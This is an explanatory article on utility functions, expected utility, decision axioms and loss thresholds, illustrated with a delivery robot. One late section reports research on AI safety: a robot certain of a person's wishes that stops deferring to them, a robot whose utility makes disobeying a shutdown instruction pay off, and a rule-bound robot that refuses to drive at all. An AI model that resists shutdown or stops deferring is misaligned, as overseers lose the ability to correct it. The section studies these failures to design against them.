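# Utility functions: how an agent's values, its losses from mistakes and its costs of acting are written down and used in planning

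## What a utility function is and what it has to record

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is whoever or whatever is choosing, such as a person, a company or a robot. When the agent can't be sure what an action will lead to, it can calculate the action's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It can then pick the action with the highest expected utility. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers use versions of this method, sometimes to describe how people choose and sometimes to advise them on how to choose well.

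A utility function is useful because it puts very different things on one scale. A plan may be quick but liable to end in an expensive accident, or safe but slow. *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, an early paper by Feldman and Sproull on planning for robots, calls weighing such plans "comparing the incomparable". Its everyday example is the choice between flying and driving, where flying is faster and safer but costs more and is subject to delay. A traveller who has put numbers on all of these can work out which to take, and what change in the fare would reverse the choice.

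When decision theorists today say that one outcome has more utility than another, they usually mean only that the agent prefers it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. They don't mean that it brings more money or pleasure, although Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill did use the word for pleasure or happiness. The preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners gives the donation the higher utility. In Arbital's online explainer *Utility function*, chocolate ice cream scores 8 and vanilla 5, and the agent wants the chocolate, not the 8. The agent doesn't need to have these numbers in its head, as long as its choices fit them. Utility theory is also separate from utilitarianism, which is a moral philosophy.

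### Where the idea came from

Seventeenth-century mathematicians held that the fair price of a gamble is its average payoff. Christiaan Huygens, for example, set a price of five shillings for a game that pays three or seven with equal chances, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. Daniel Bernoulli rejected this rule in a 1738 Latin paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He objected that it ignores who is gambling. A very poor man with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing would do well to sell his ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it. Bernoulli therefore averaged the utility of the gains instead of the gains themselves.

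One of Bernoulli's examples resembles many planning problems. A Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred usually fail to arrive, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. Under the old rule of maximizing expected money, he should refuse it. Bernoulli assumed that an extra ruble adds less utility the more a person already owns, and found that the merchant should buy the insurance unless he has more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

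Economists took up the theory in the 1870s and had mostly dropped it by the early 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944 with a version that starts from the agent's preferences and a few axioms about them, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to choices where nobody knows the objective probabilities. Meanwhile, Abraham Wald was rebuilding statistics along similar lines. His 1939 paper defined loss functions, which score how bad a wrong decision is, and treated testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity as special cases of one decision problem (MacTutor, *Abraham Wald*). His later book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), describes an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what share of them is defective. Checking every item costs too much, so the inspector must keep down both the loss from a wrong verdict and the cost of inspection.

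Classical AI planning programs looked for a sequence of actions that reached a goal, and treated all such sequences as equally good. In the 1970s, Feldman and Sproull added utilities to a standard problem of this kind, in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb it. They gave eating a utility of 200 and each step a negative utility, so the program could tell a good box from a bad one. By the 1990s there was a large literature on decision-theoretic planning, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) describe in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* as the search for plans with high expected utility rather than plans that are sure to achieve certain goals.

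### The parts of a decision

Most of the vocabulary comes from that last field. A state is a description of the world at one moment. An action is something the agent does to change the state. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that tries to move to the next room. It might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. The model must also cover events that the agent doesn't control. In their example, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot does, and the robot needs that figure to predict what it will find in the mailroom.

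A history is a whole sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. A situation here is what the agent has observed and remembers, which may be much less than the true state. For example, the office robot can't see the mailbox from the hallway. For an agent that chooses only once, a policy is just a choice. Planning over many steps uses the same concepts but needs additional methods.

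An outcome is whatever the choice leads to, described in all the respects the agent cares about. If the agent cares about wear on its wheels, then arriving with worn wheels and arriving with fresh ones are different outcomes, and the utility function must assign a number to each. Philosophers often use "state" only for things outside the agent's control, such as whether it rains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. In AI planning, the state also includes things the agent can change, such as its own position.

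With these in hand, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. The agent works this out for each action open to it and takes the one with the highest total.

The probabilities in the formula come from the transition model and describe what is likely to happen, while the utilities describe how much it matters. Learning that a floor is wet should change only the probabilities, and learning that a sample is irreplaceable should change only the utilities. The two also need different evidence. An engineer can check a 5% risk of falling by counting falls, but they can't work out how bad a broken sample is that way. Somebody has to decide that, or find out what the people who want the sample think.

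David Lewis and other philosophers have interpreted the probabilities as a person's beliefs and the utilities as the person's desires. Moscati thinks this is debatable, since it is controversial whether the utility function really captures desires. A robot's designer can use the formula without deciding whether this interpretation is right.

Decision theorists also disagree about what P(*o* | *a*) means. Evidential decision theorists read it as an ordinary conditional probability: how likely *o* is, given that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theorists count only what *a* would bring about. The two readings give different answers in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing in a box, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice. They give the same answer in more ordinary cases, where the choice is no evidence about the circumstances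 surrounding it. Planning models mostly avoid the issue. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their model has a separate set of probabilities for each action and no probability that the agent will choose a given action, so its transition probabilities aren't true conditional probabilities.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a laboratory sample across a building. A delivered sample is worth 50. If the robot falls, the sample breaks, and that counts as −100. The short route runs past some stairs, where the robot falls on 5% of trips. The long route is safe. Each route also has an action cost, which is the time, energy and wear the trip uses up whether or not it succeeds. This cost is 2 for the short route and 8 for the long one. A robot that never leaves its dock scores 0.

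This is a simplified version of a problem that Poole and Mackworth (2023) set their students in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*. The University of Waterloo's teaching handout *Evaluating a Decision Network* makes the same simplifying assumption that accidents can't happen on the long route.

There are three possible outcomes:

| Route | What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
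| Short | Sample delivered | 0.95 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Short | Robot falls, sample breaks | 0.05 | −100 − 2 = −102 |
| Long | Sample delivered | 1 | 50 − 8 = 42 |

The short route has an expected utility of 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × (−102) = 45.6 − 5.1 = 40.5. The long route has 42, so the robot should take the long route.

The short route is narrowly the worse choice, even though it turns out better, by 48 to 42, on 95 trips out of 100. Its losses on the other five trips are large enough to outweigh those gains. A robot that planned only for the most likely outcome would take the short route every time.

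Because the margin is only 1.5, small changes to the inputs reverse the choice:

| What the robot works with | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the figures above | 40.5 | 42 | Long |
| Breakage scored 0 instead of −100 | 45.5 | 42 | Short |
| Risk of a fall 2% instead of 5% | 45 | 42 | Short |
| Risk of 2%, action costs dropped | 47 | 50 | Long |

A utility function has to record the loss from breaking the sample. A designer might easily reward delivery and give a broken sample a 0, thinking that a failed trip should earn no reward, but this rates breaking the sample the same as leaving it on the shelf, apart from the 2 points deducted for the trip. The robot then goes past the stairs, even though its information about them hasn't changed. Virginia Tech's course notes *Decisions and Utility* say that an agent needs the cost of a mistake as well as the probability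 of an outcome.

With the risk at 2%, the utilities are unchanged, but the new probabilities give the short route the higher expected utility. If the 2% is correct, the short route is the right choice, even though the robot will still fall on about one trip in fifty. Feldman and Sproull write that maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee good outcomes, "only good strategies". If the true risk is 5%, the robot's utility function is still right, but the error in its model leads it to take the short route, whose real expected utility is 40.5, 1.5 points below the long route's.

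Without action costs, the robot would take the long route to avoid any risk of a fall, however small. The long route would be worth 50 for certain, which is the most the robot can get, and any risk of a fall would make the short route worth less. The robot would choose the long route even if the chance of a fall were one in a million and the detour took all afternoon, because the length of the detour would not lower its utility.

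The textbook original has a further option, which shows a different use for the numbers. In *One-Off Decisions*, the textbook section that goes with the lecture, the robot can also wear pads. These leave the chance of an accident alone (20% on the short way, 1% on the long way) but make an accident less severe, and they add weight. On the short way, pads lower the utility of a clean run from 100 to 95 and raise the utility of an accident from 3 to 35. The four plans come out like this:

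| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| With pads | 83 | 74.55 |
| Without pads | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The two routes are nearly equally good without pads, but with pads the short route is clearly better and is the best plan overall. A robot that could consider only how likely an accident was would have no reason to use the pads, since they don't prevent accidents.

That table also scores each outcome as a whole, whereas the simpler robot's utilities are sums of a payoff and a cost. Adding parts up is convenient, but as Poole and Mackworth explain, it assumes that each part makes the same difference whatever the others are. This is true in the simpler example, where the short route's cost is 2 whether the sample arrives or breaks. It isn't true of the textbook's figures. Without pads, going the long way instead of the short way takes 20 points off a trip with no accident but only 3 off a trip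 with one, presumably because being quick matters little once the robot is badly damaged.

### Why a ranking is not enough

An agent that is uncertain what its actions will lead to needs numbers for the possible outcomes, not just a ranking from best to worst. A ranking is enough when the agent knows what each action will lead to, and it is simpler to write down, because people often find it easy to say which of two outcomes they prefer and hard to say by how much. *Values*, a short introduction to how agents represent what they are trying to achieve, gives an example in which going left keeps things as they are and going right leads to something better or something worse. A ranking of the three results is not enough to determine whether the chance of the better one is worth the risk of the worse one.

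The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

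The robot's three outcomes also keep their order if a breakage is scored at 0 instead of −100. Quick delivery is still best at 48, slow delivery is next at 42, and a fall is last, at −2 instead of −102. A designer who checked only the ranking would accept both versions, but the one that scores a breakage at 0 sends the robot past the stairs.

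## How preferences are turned into numbers

A ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to set the delivery robot's utilities, such as 50 for a delivered sample and −100 for a broken one. Decision theorists call numbers that record only the order of outcomes *ordinal* utilities. Calculating an expected utility requires *cardinal* utilities, which also record how much better one outcome is than another.

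A roboticist can score a plan by a quantity that is already a number, such as the time the plan takes or the battery charge it leaves, as LaValle (2020) points out in *Comparing rewards*. But Bernoulli's objection to averaging money applies to such quantities too. One of LaValle's gambles pays 3,000 euros with probability 2/3 and costs 3,000 euros with probability 1/3. Its average payoff is 1,000 euros, but someone who can't afford the loss has good reason to prefer a certain 1,000.

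### The standard gamble

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, proposed measuring utilities by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller can choose Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. They take the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok if it is close to 0. Somewhere in between, they don't mind which they get. If that happens at *p* = 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

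This procedure is the standard gamble, and the robot's designer could use it too. The best outcome is a quick delivery and the worst is a fall. The designer would decide what chance of a quick delivery, with a fall otherwise, is as good as a certain slow delivery. With utilities of 48 for a quick delivery, 42 for a slow one and −102 for a fall, that chance is 96%, because 42 lies 96% of the way from −102 to 48. The designer would therefore accept up to a 4% risk of a fall to avoid the detour, which is why the robot took the long route at a risk of 5% and the short one at 2%.

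If a breakage scores 0 instead of −100, the answer becomes 88%. The designer can now see a mistake that a ranking would hide, because accepting this score means agreeing that it is acceptable to break up to 12% of the samples to skip the detour.

The method also works for money. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) describes an agent that prefers $300,000 to an even chance of $1 million or nothing, but prefers that gamble to $275,000. It would give up a certain $500,000 only for a more than 73% chance of the million. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, then $500,000 has a utility of about 0.73 and $300,000 a little over 0.5.

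People's answers are harder to interpret than this agent's because a single answer can have more than one explanation. Someone who is indifferent between $10 and a 60% chance of $20 may value the second ten dollars less than the first, or may value both equally but treat a 60% chance as if it were about even.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The standard gamble assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows from four simpler conditions on the agent's preferences. Below, A, B and C are outcomes or lotteries, A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)B gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise.

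*Completeness* requires that, for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition, because indifference is a judgement about how the two compare. Someone with no view on how they compare would violate it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives justice and mercy as values that a person might be unable to compare.

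*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Suppose someone violates this by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If they have tea, they should be willing to pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. They end up with tea again but have lost three pennies, and the cycle can repeat. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

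Under the independence axiom, A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p* above 0. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same weighting. One coin gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted and whatever they think of chocolate.

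Under the *continuity* axiom, if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability *p* for which B ~ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C. If the apple is the best option and the chocolate the worst, some weighted coin flip between those two is exactly as good as the banana. LaValle (2020), in *Axioms of rationality*, sums this up as "There is no heaven or hell". No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides the choice.

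The theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The main part of the proof is the standard gamble again:

1. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.
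2. By continuity, every other outcome *o* is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Let *u*(*o*) be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. There is only one such number, because independence implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is always better.
3. Take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with the equivalent gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent to the replacement.
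4. What remains is a two-stage gamble between the best and the worst outcome. The overall chance of the best is Σ *pᵢ* × *u*(*oᵢ*), which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
5. Any two lotteries now differ only in their chance of the best outcome. The agent prefers the one with the larger chance, and so the one with the higher expected utility.

Suppose the robot could take a third route, with a 60% chance of a quick delivery, a 39% chance of a slow delivery and a 1% chance of a fall. A slow delivery is as good as a 96% chance of a quick one, with a fall otherwise. The third route is therefore as good as a 97.4% chance of a quick delivery and a 2.6% chance of a fall, since 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.96 ≈ 0.974. This is better than the long route, which is as good as a 96% chance of a quick delivery.

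Step 4 treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chance of each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat this as a technical assumption, while Poole and Mackworth list it as an axiom and nickname it "no fun in gambling". They add that if an agent enjoys gambling, the enjoyment belongs in the description of the outcome.

The outcomes can also be whole histories, but Bowling and colleagues prove that splitting a history's utility into a reward for each step requires a further axiom. Savage's theorem covers agents that don't know the probabilities. It starts from their preferences among acts whose results depend on facts such as tomorrow's weather on a mountain, and derives both a utility function and a single set of probabilities. This works because we can infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than the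 same prize on tails must think heads more likely, provided they care how the coin lands only because of the prize.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

The 0-to-1 scale is a convention. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, because each lottery's expected utility changes from EU to *a* × EU + *b* and the lotteries stay in the same order. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works the same way, with *a* = 9/5 and *b* = 32. For the robot, multiplying the standard-gamble utilities by 150 and subtracting 102 gives back 48, 42 and −102.

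The same change has to apply to every outcome. Adding 20 points to deliveries alone would widen the gap between delivering and falling, so the robot would give up more to avoid a fall. Squaring the traveller's utilities isn't allowed either, because although it keeps their order, it lowers Bangkok from 0.75 to 0.5625, and a 60% chance of Cardiff would then wrongly rank above it.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless. The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally be 1, 4 and 5. Bangkok has 75% of Cardiff's utility on the old scale and 80% on the new one. The ratio between two gaps does stay the same. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

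For the same reason, nobody can compare two agents' raw numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two people who give identical answers about the three cities, though one would be overjoyed to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their answers are no help in deciding who should go to Cardiff if only one of them can.

A robot that serves two people can't simply add up their utilities, because multiplying one person's numbers by ten wouldn't change that person's own choices but would make the robot favor their wishes over the other person's almost every time. The designer could first put both people on a 0-to-1 scale, but that means deciding how much each person's wishes should count, and the axioms don't justify this decision over any other.

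### Building a large utility function from small ones

The standard gamble takes one question for each outcome between the best and the worst. But an outcome described by ten yes-or-no attributes can take 1,024 forms, which means 1,022 questions. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, therefore look for regularities that let a designer assess the attributes separately. The simplest result is a weighted sum:

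U(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) = *k*₁*u*₁(*a*₁) + … + *kₙuₙ*(*aₙ*)

Here each *uᵢ* scores one attribute from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and the weights *kᵢ* add up to 1. The designer finds each weight with a standard gamble, which offers some chance of getting every attribute at its best and otherwise gives every attribute at its worst. The weight *kᵢ* is the chance that makes this gamble exactly as good as a certain outcome with attribute *i* at its best and all the others at their worst. Ten yes-or-no attributes now need only nine questions, since the last weight is 1 minus the sum of the others.

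The ratio of two weights determines how much of one attribute the agent will give up for another. Each weight also depends on the range of its attribute. The weight on time, for example, reflects the difference between the slowest and fastest deliveries under consideration, so a designer who adds a much slower route has to set that weight again.

A weighted sum is right only if the agent's preferences have a certain structure. Haddawy and Hanks take the conditions from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 work on decisions with several attributes, and illustrate them with wealth and fame:

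- Wealth is *preferentially independent* of fame if the agent ranks levels of wealth in the same order however famous it is. It might prefer being rich to being poor whether it is famous, anonymous or infamous.
- Wealth is *utility independent* of fame if the agent's preferences among gambles on wealth are also the same at every level of fame. An agent that takes more risks with money once it is famous fails this condition, even if it always prefers being rich.
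- The two are *additive independent* if the agent cares only about its chances of each level of wealth and its chances of each level of fame, and not about which levels come together.

Utility independence in both directions gives a formula with one extra term, where *w* is wealth and *f* is fame:

U(*w*, *f*) = *k*₁*u*₁(*w*) + *k*₂*u*₂(*f*) + *k*₃*u*₁(*w*)*u*₂(*f*)

Additive independence removes the last term, so the utilities of the separate attributes add. A designer can test for it by offering the agent a choice between two coin tosses. One leads to being poor and famous or to being rich and anonymous. The other leads to being poor and anonymous or to being rich and famous. Both give an even chance of riches and an even chance of fame, so an agent whose utilities add must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants to be sure of at least riches or fame will choose the first toss, so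 an additive utility function would misrepresent their preferences.

Adding goes badly wrong in an example from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, where an agent books travel for a customer:

| Plane booked | Hotel booked | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| No | No | 20 |

Having neither booking has a utility of 20. A plane booking alone lowers this by 20, and a hotel booking alone lowers it by 10. If these effects added up, the complete holiday would score 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, the worst of the four outcomes, and the agent would book nothing. Even preferential independence fails here, because a plane booking is an improvement only if there is also a hotel booking.

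Poole and Mackworth call such attributes complements. Two outings on the same day may be substitutes, meaning that having both is worth less than the sum of their separate values. An extra term handles either case. For the holiday, this term adds 110 points only when both bookings exist. Designers often start with terms for the single attributes and a few pairs, since including every combination would again require all 1,024 numbers.

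Haddawy and Hanks have another solution for cases where a truck has to be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. and either one alone is of little use. They treat the two as parts of a single goal. They also warn against confusing what the agent values with what it can achieve. Suppose a truck must be clean and at the depot by noon, and the only road there is muddy. Doing both may be impossible, but a clean truck could still be worth the same wherever it is parked, so the effect of the mud belongs in the transition model.

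### Allais and independence

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem reasonable to many people and break the independence axiom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are these:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
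| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they see no point in risking a certain $2,400 for an extra $100. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably get nothing either way and one more losing ticket hardly matters.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Preferring L2 to L1 means that *u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400), so 0.34*u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse inequality. The two pairs differ only in the prize for tickets 35–100. Within each pair, both lotteries give the same prize for those tickets, so by independence that prize should not affect the choice.

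One reply is that people make mistakes. Poole and Mackworth describe a study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a gamble that would save 200 on average. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain result, now worded as 400 people dying. Hardly anyone would defend that reversal as rational. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Allais, though, because many people stand by his pattern of choices and deny that it is irrational.

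A second reply is that the table omits how the agent feels about getting nothing. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel much worse than getting nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. If so, the two zeros are different outcomes and need different utilities, which removes the contradiction. This fits the rule that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. But if defenders of the axiom may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, they can make any pattern of behaviour fit the axiom, and it then rules nothing out.

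Peter Hammond's 1988 defence of independence concerns planning over time. Suppose that whoever draws the ticket first announces only whether its number is above 34. If it isn't, the person choosing has the same options in both cases: $2,400 for certain, or 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Someone with Allais's preferences planned to take the sure money in one case and the gamble in the other. If they care only about what can still happen, they will choose the same thing both times, abandoning one of their plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond proved more generally that agents who don't maximize expected utility either act inconsistently over time or take account of more than consequences. This is a good reason for independence in a robot that replans at every step by looking only at what lies ahead, but it has less force for a person who thinks that the chances they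 gave up still matter.

### Values that resist comparison

Completeness is doubtful when the options are very different. Someone choosing between a career in the military and one as a priest may find neither better, without finding them equally good. Philosophers test for this by "sweetening" one option, for example by slightly raising the military salary. If the person found the two careers equally good, the higher salary would make them prefer the military. For many people it wouldn't, although they would prefer the military career with the higher salary to the same career without it.

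Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it shows a preference, at least implicitly. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses get completeness automatically. But their definition doesn't distinguish a person who judges one career better than another from a person who chooses it by tossing a coin. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and many of them think a rational person doesn't need a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's weaker requirement, which allows gaps in a person's preferences as long as the person could fill them in without breaking the other axioms.

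Some defenders say that one career is better for the person, or that the two are equal, but the person can't tell which. They can then treat the problem as ordinary uncertainty, giving a probability to each possible ranking and maximizing expected utility.

Preferences can be represented by numbers even without completeness. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that at least one utility function is still consistent with all the preferences the agent does have. Later theorists use the whole set of such functions. If every function in the set gives A a higher expected utility than B, the agent prefers A. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, A and B are incomparable.

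The committee still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose one member ranks three options in the order A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. Aumann's rule allows any option unless all members agree that some particular alternative is better, so it allows all three. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule allows only options that at least one member ranks first, which excludes B. Neither rule picks a single option here, so an agent with incomplete preferences still needs a way to choose among the allowed options, such as flipping a coin.

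### Absolute priorities

Many people say that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. If they mean it, they violate continuity. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. In doing so they would accept a tiny risk of being hit by a car, so they do put a limit on how much safety is worth.

The reply shows how people behave, but some may still want to give one value absolute priority on principle. They can do this with a *lexicographic* utility function, which gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If the first number is for survival and the second for money, no sum of money can make up for a death.

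No probability in the standard gamble then makes the agent indifferent. Let A be surviving with $10 more, B surviving with nothing extra, and C dying. Any lottery between A and C with some chance of C is worse than B, and a lottery with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. The three outcomes therefore can't be placed on a single utility scale.

When one value has absolute priority, the values ranked below it tend to have little effect on the choice. If a planner compares plans by risk of death and uses money only to break ties, money almost never matters, because almost any two plans differ slightly in their risk of death. A designer could treat risks below some threshold as zero, but a long series of such risks can add up to a large one.

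### The case for giving up both axioms in AI

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) argues that safe AI systems need to drop both completeness and continuity. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values outweigh any amount of others, so they have no common exchange rate.

In one model, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility, which it has to learn from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new plan at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the plan or switches the robot off. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of what they want, deferring is never the best option, since it only gives the person a chance to make a mistake. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

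Incomparable options make this worse. Suppose a person judges by two utility functions, and a trainer makes them choose between options that are each better on one. They may weigh the functions slightly differently each time, and so choose one option today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to the person, even though they were rational. Benavoli and colleagues say that the usual way of aligning language models has this flaw, because it makes people pick one of two answers. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the two, and having the robot learn several utility functions.

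This is a good argument for collecting better data, but it is less convincing as proof that incomplete preferences are necessary, because the harm depends on the robot's certainty. The paper's results show that a robot uncertain about a single utility function may still defer to a person who seems to make errors, depending on the numbers.

The argument against continuity concerns shutdown. Suppose a robot's utility is the sum of a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction and the value of the tasks it completes. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth up to 10, the robot does better by disobeying when that lets it complete eleven more tasks at full value. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of tasks required. With an infinite bonus, all obedient plans have the same infinite utility, so the robot can't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic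 function that compares plans by obedience first, and by tasks only when obedience is equal.

The proposal works in its own model, where each plan either obeys the instruction or doesn't, so many plans tie on obedience. A large finite bonus for obedience would also work there if the designer could cap the total value of the tasks, so the case for a lexicographic function depends on there being no cap. Outside the model, plans may differ slightly in the probability that a shutdown succeeds, and the robot would then sacrifice any amount of useful work for the smallest improvement in that probability.

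Benavoli and colleagues recognize this difficulty for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put the rule first might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. They consider shutdown easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. They leave how to build a lexicographic utility function into a real system for future work.

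## The loss from mistakes and when to act

An act's loss is the utility it gives up compared with the best act in the same state. If U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, then

L(*a*, *s*) = max U(*b*, *s*) − U(*a*, *s*), taking the maximum over every act *b* open to the agent.

The state here covers whatever the agent doesn't know when it chooses and can't affect by choosing. Suppose the floor by the stairs is slippery on 5% of days, and the delivery robot falls on the short route on exactly those days. Its utilities then give these losses:

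| Floor by the stairs | Utility of short route | Utility of long route | Loss of short route | Loss of long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (95%) | 48 | 42 | 0 | 6 |
| Slippery (5%) | −102 | 42 | 144 | 0 |

The short route has an expected loss of 0.05 × 144 = 7.2, and the long route has an expected loss of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The robot should take the long route because its expected loss is 1.5 lower, the same margin as before.

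Choosing the act with the lowest expected loss gives the same result as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected loss is the expected utility of an agent that knew the state and always chose the best act for it, minus the expected utility of the act itself. The first term is the same for every act, so a lower expected loss means a higher expected utility. This argument would fail if the robot's choice of route changed the chance of a slippery floor, because the first term would then differ between routes.

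Some authors call this loss "regret". Others use the word only for the part the agent could have avoided, which is the highest expected utility available minus the expected utility of the act it chose. If the robot takes the short route, its expected loss is 7.2, but 5.7 of this would remain even if it made the better choice, because it can't tell in advance which days are slippery. Its regret in the narrower sense, used from here on, is 1.5.

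### A threshold for yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions are between acting and not acting, and either choice can be a mistake. A false positive is acting when no action was needed, and a false negative is not acting when action was needed. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college that can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. The loss is 100 if the college gives unnecessary support, 1,000 if it fails to support a student who then drops out, and zero if it makes the right choice.

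If the probability of dropping out is *p*, offering support has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP, where *c*_FP is the cost of a false positive. Holding back has an expected loss of *p* × *c*_FN, where *c*_FN is the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

*p** = *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN),

and the college should act when *p* is at or above this threshold. Here the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. The college should therefore help a student with a 10% risk of dropping out, even though nine in ten such students would have stayed anyway. Supporting ten of them wastes 900 on average, while ignoring all ten loses 1,000.

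The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of mistake. Losses of 1 and 10 give a threshold of 0.091, as does any other pair in the same ratio. Equal losses give 0.5, and swapping the 1 and the 10 raises the threshold to 0.909.

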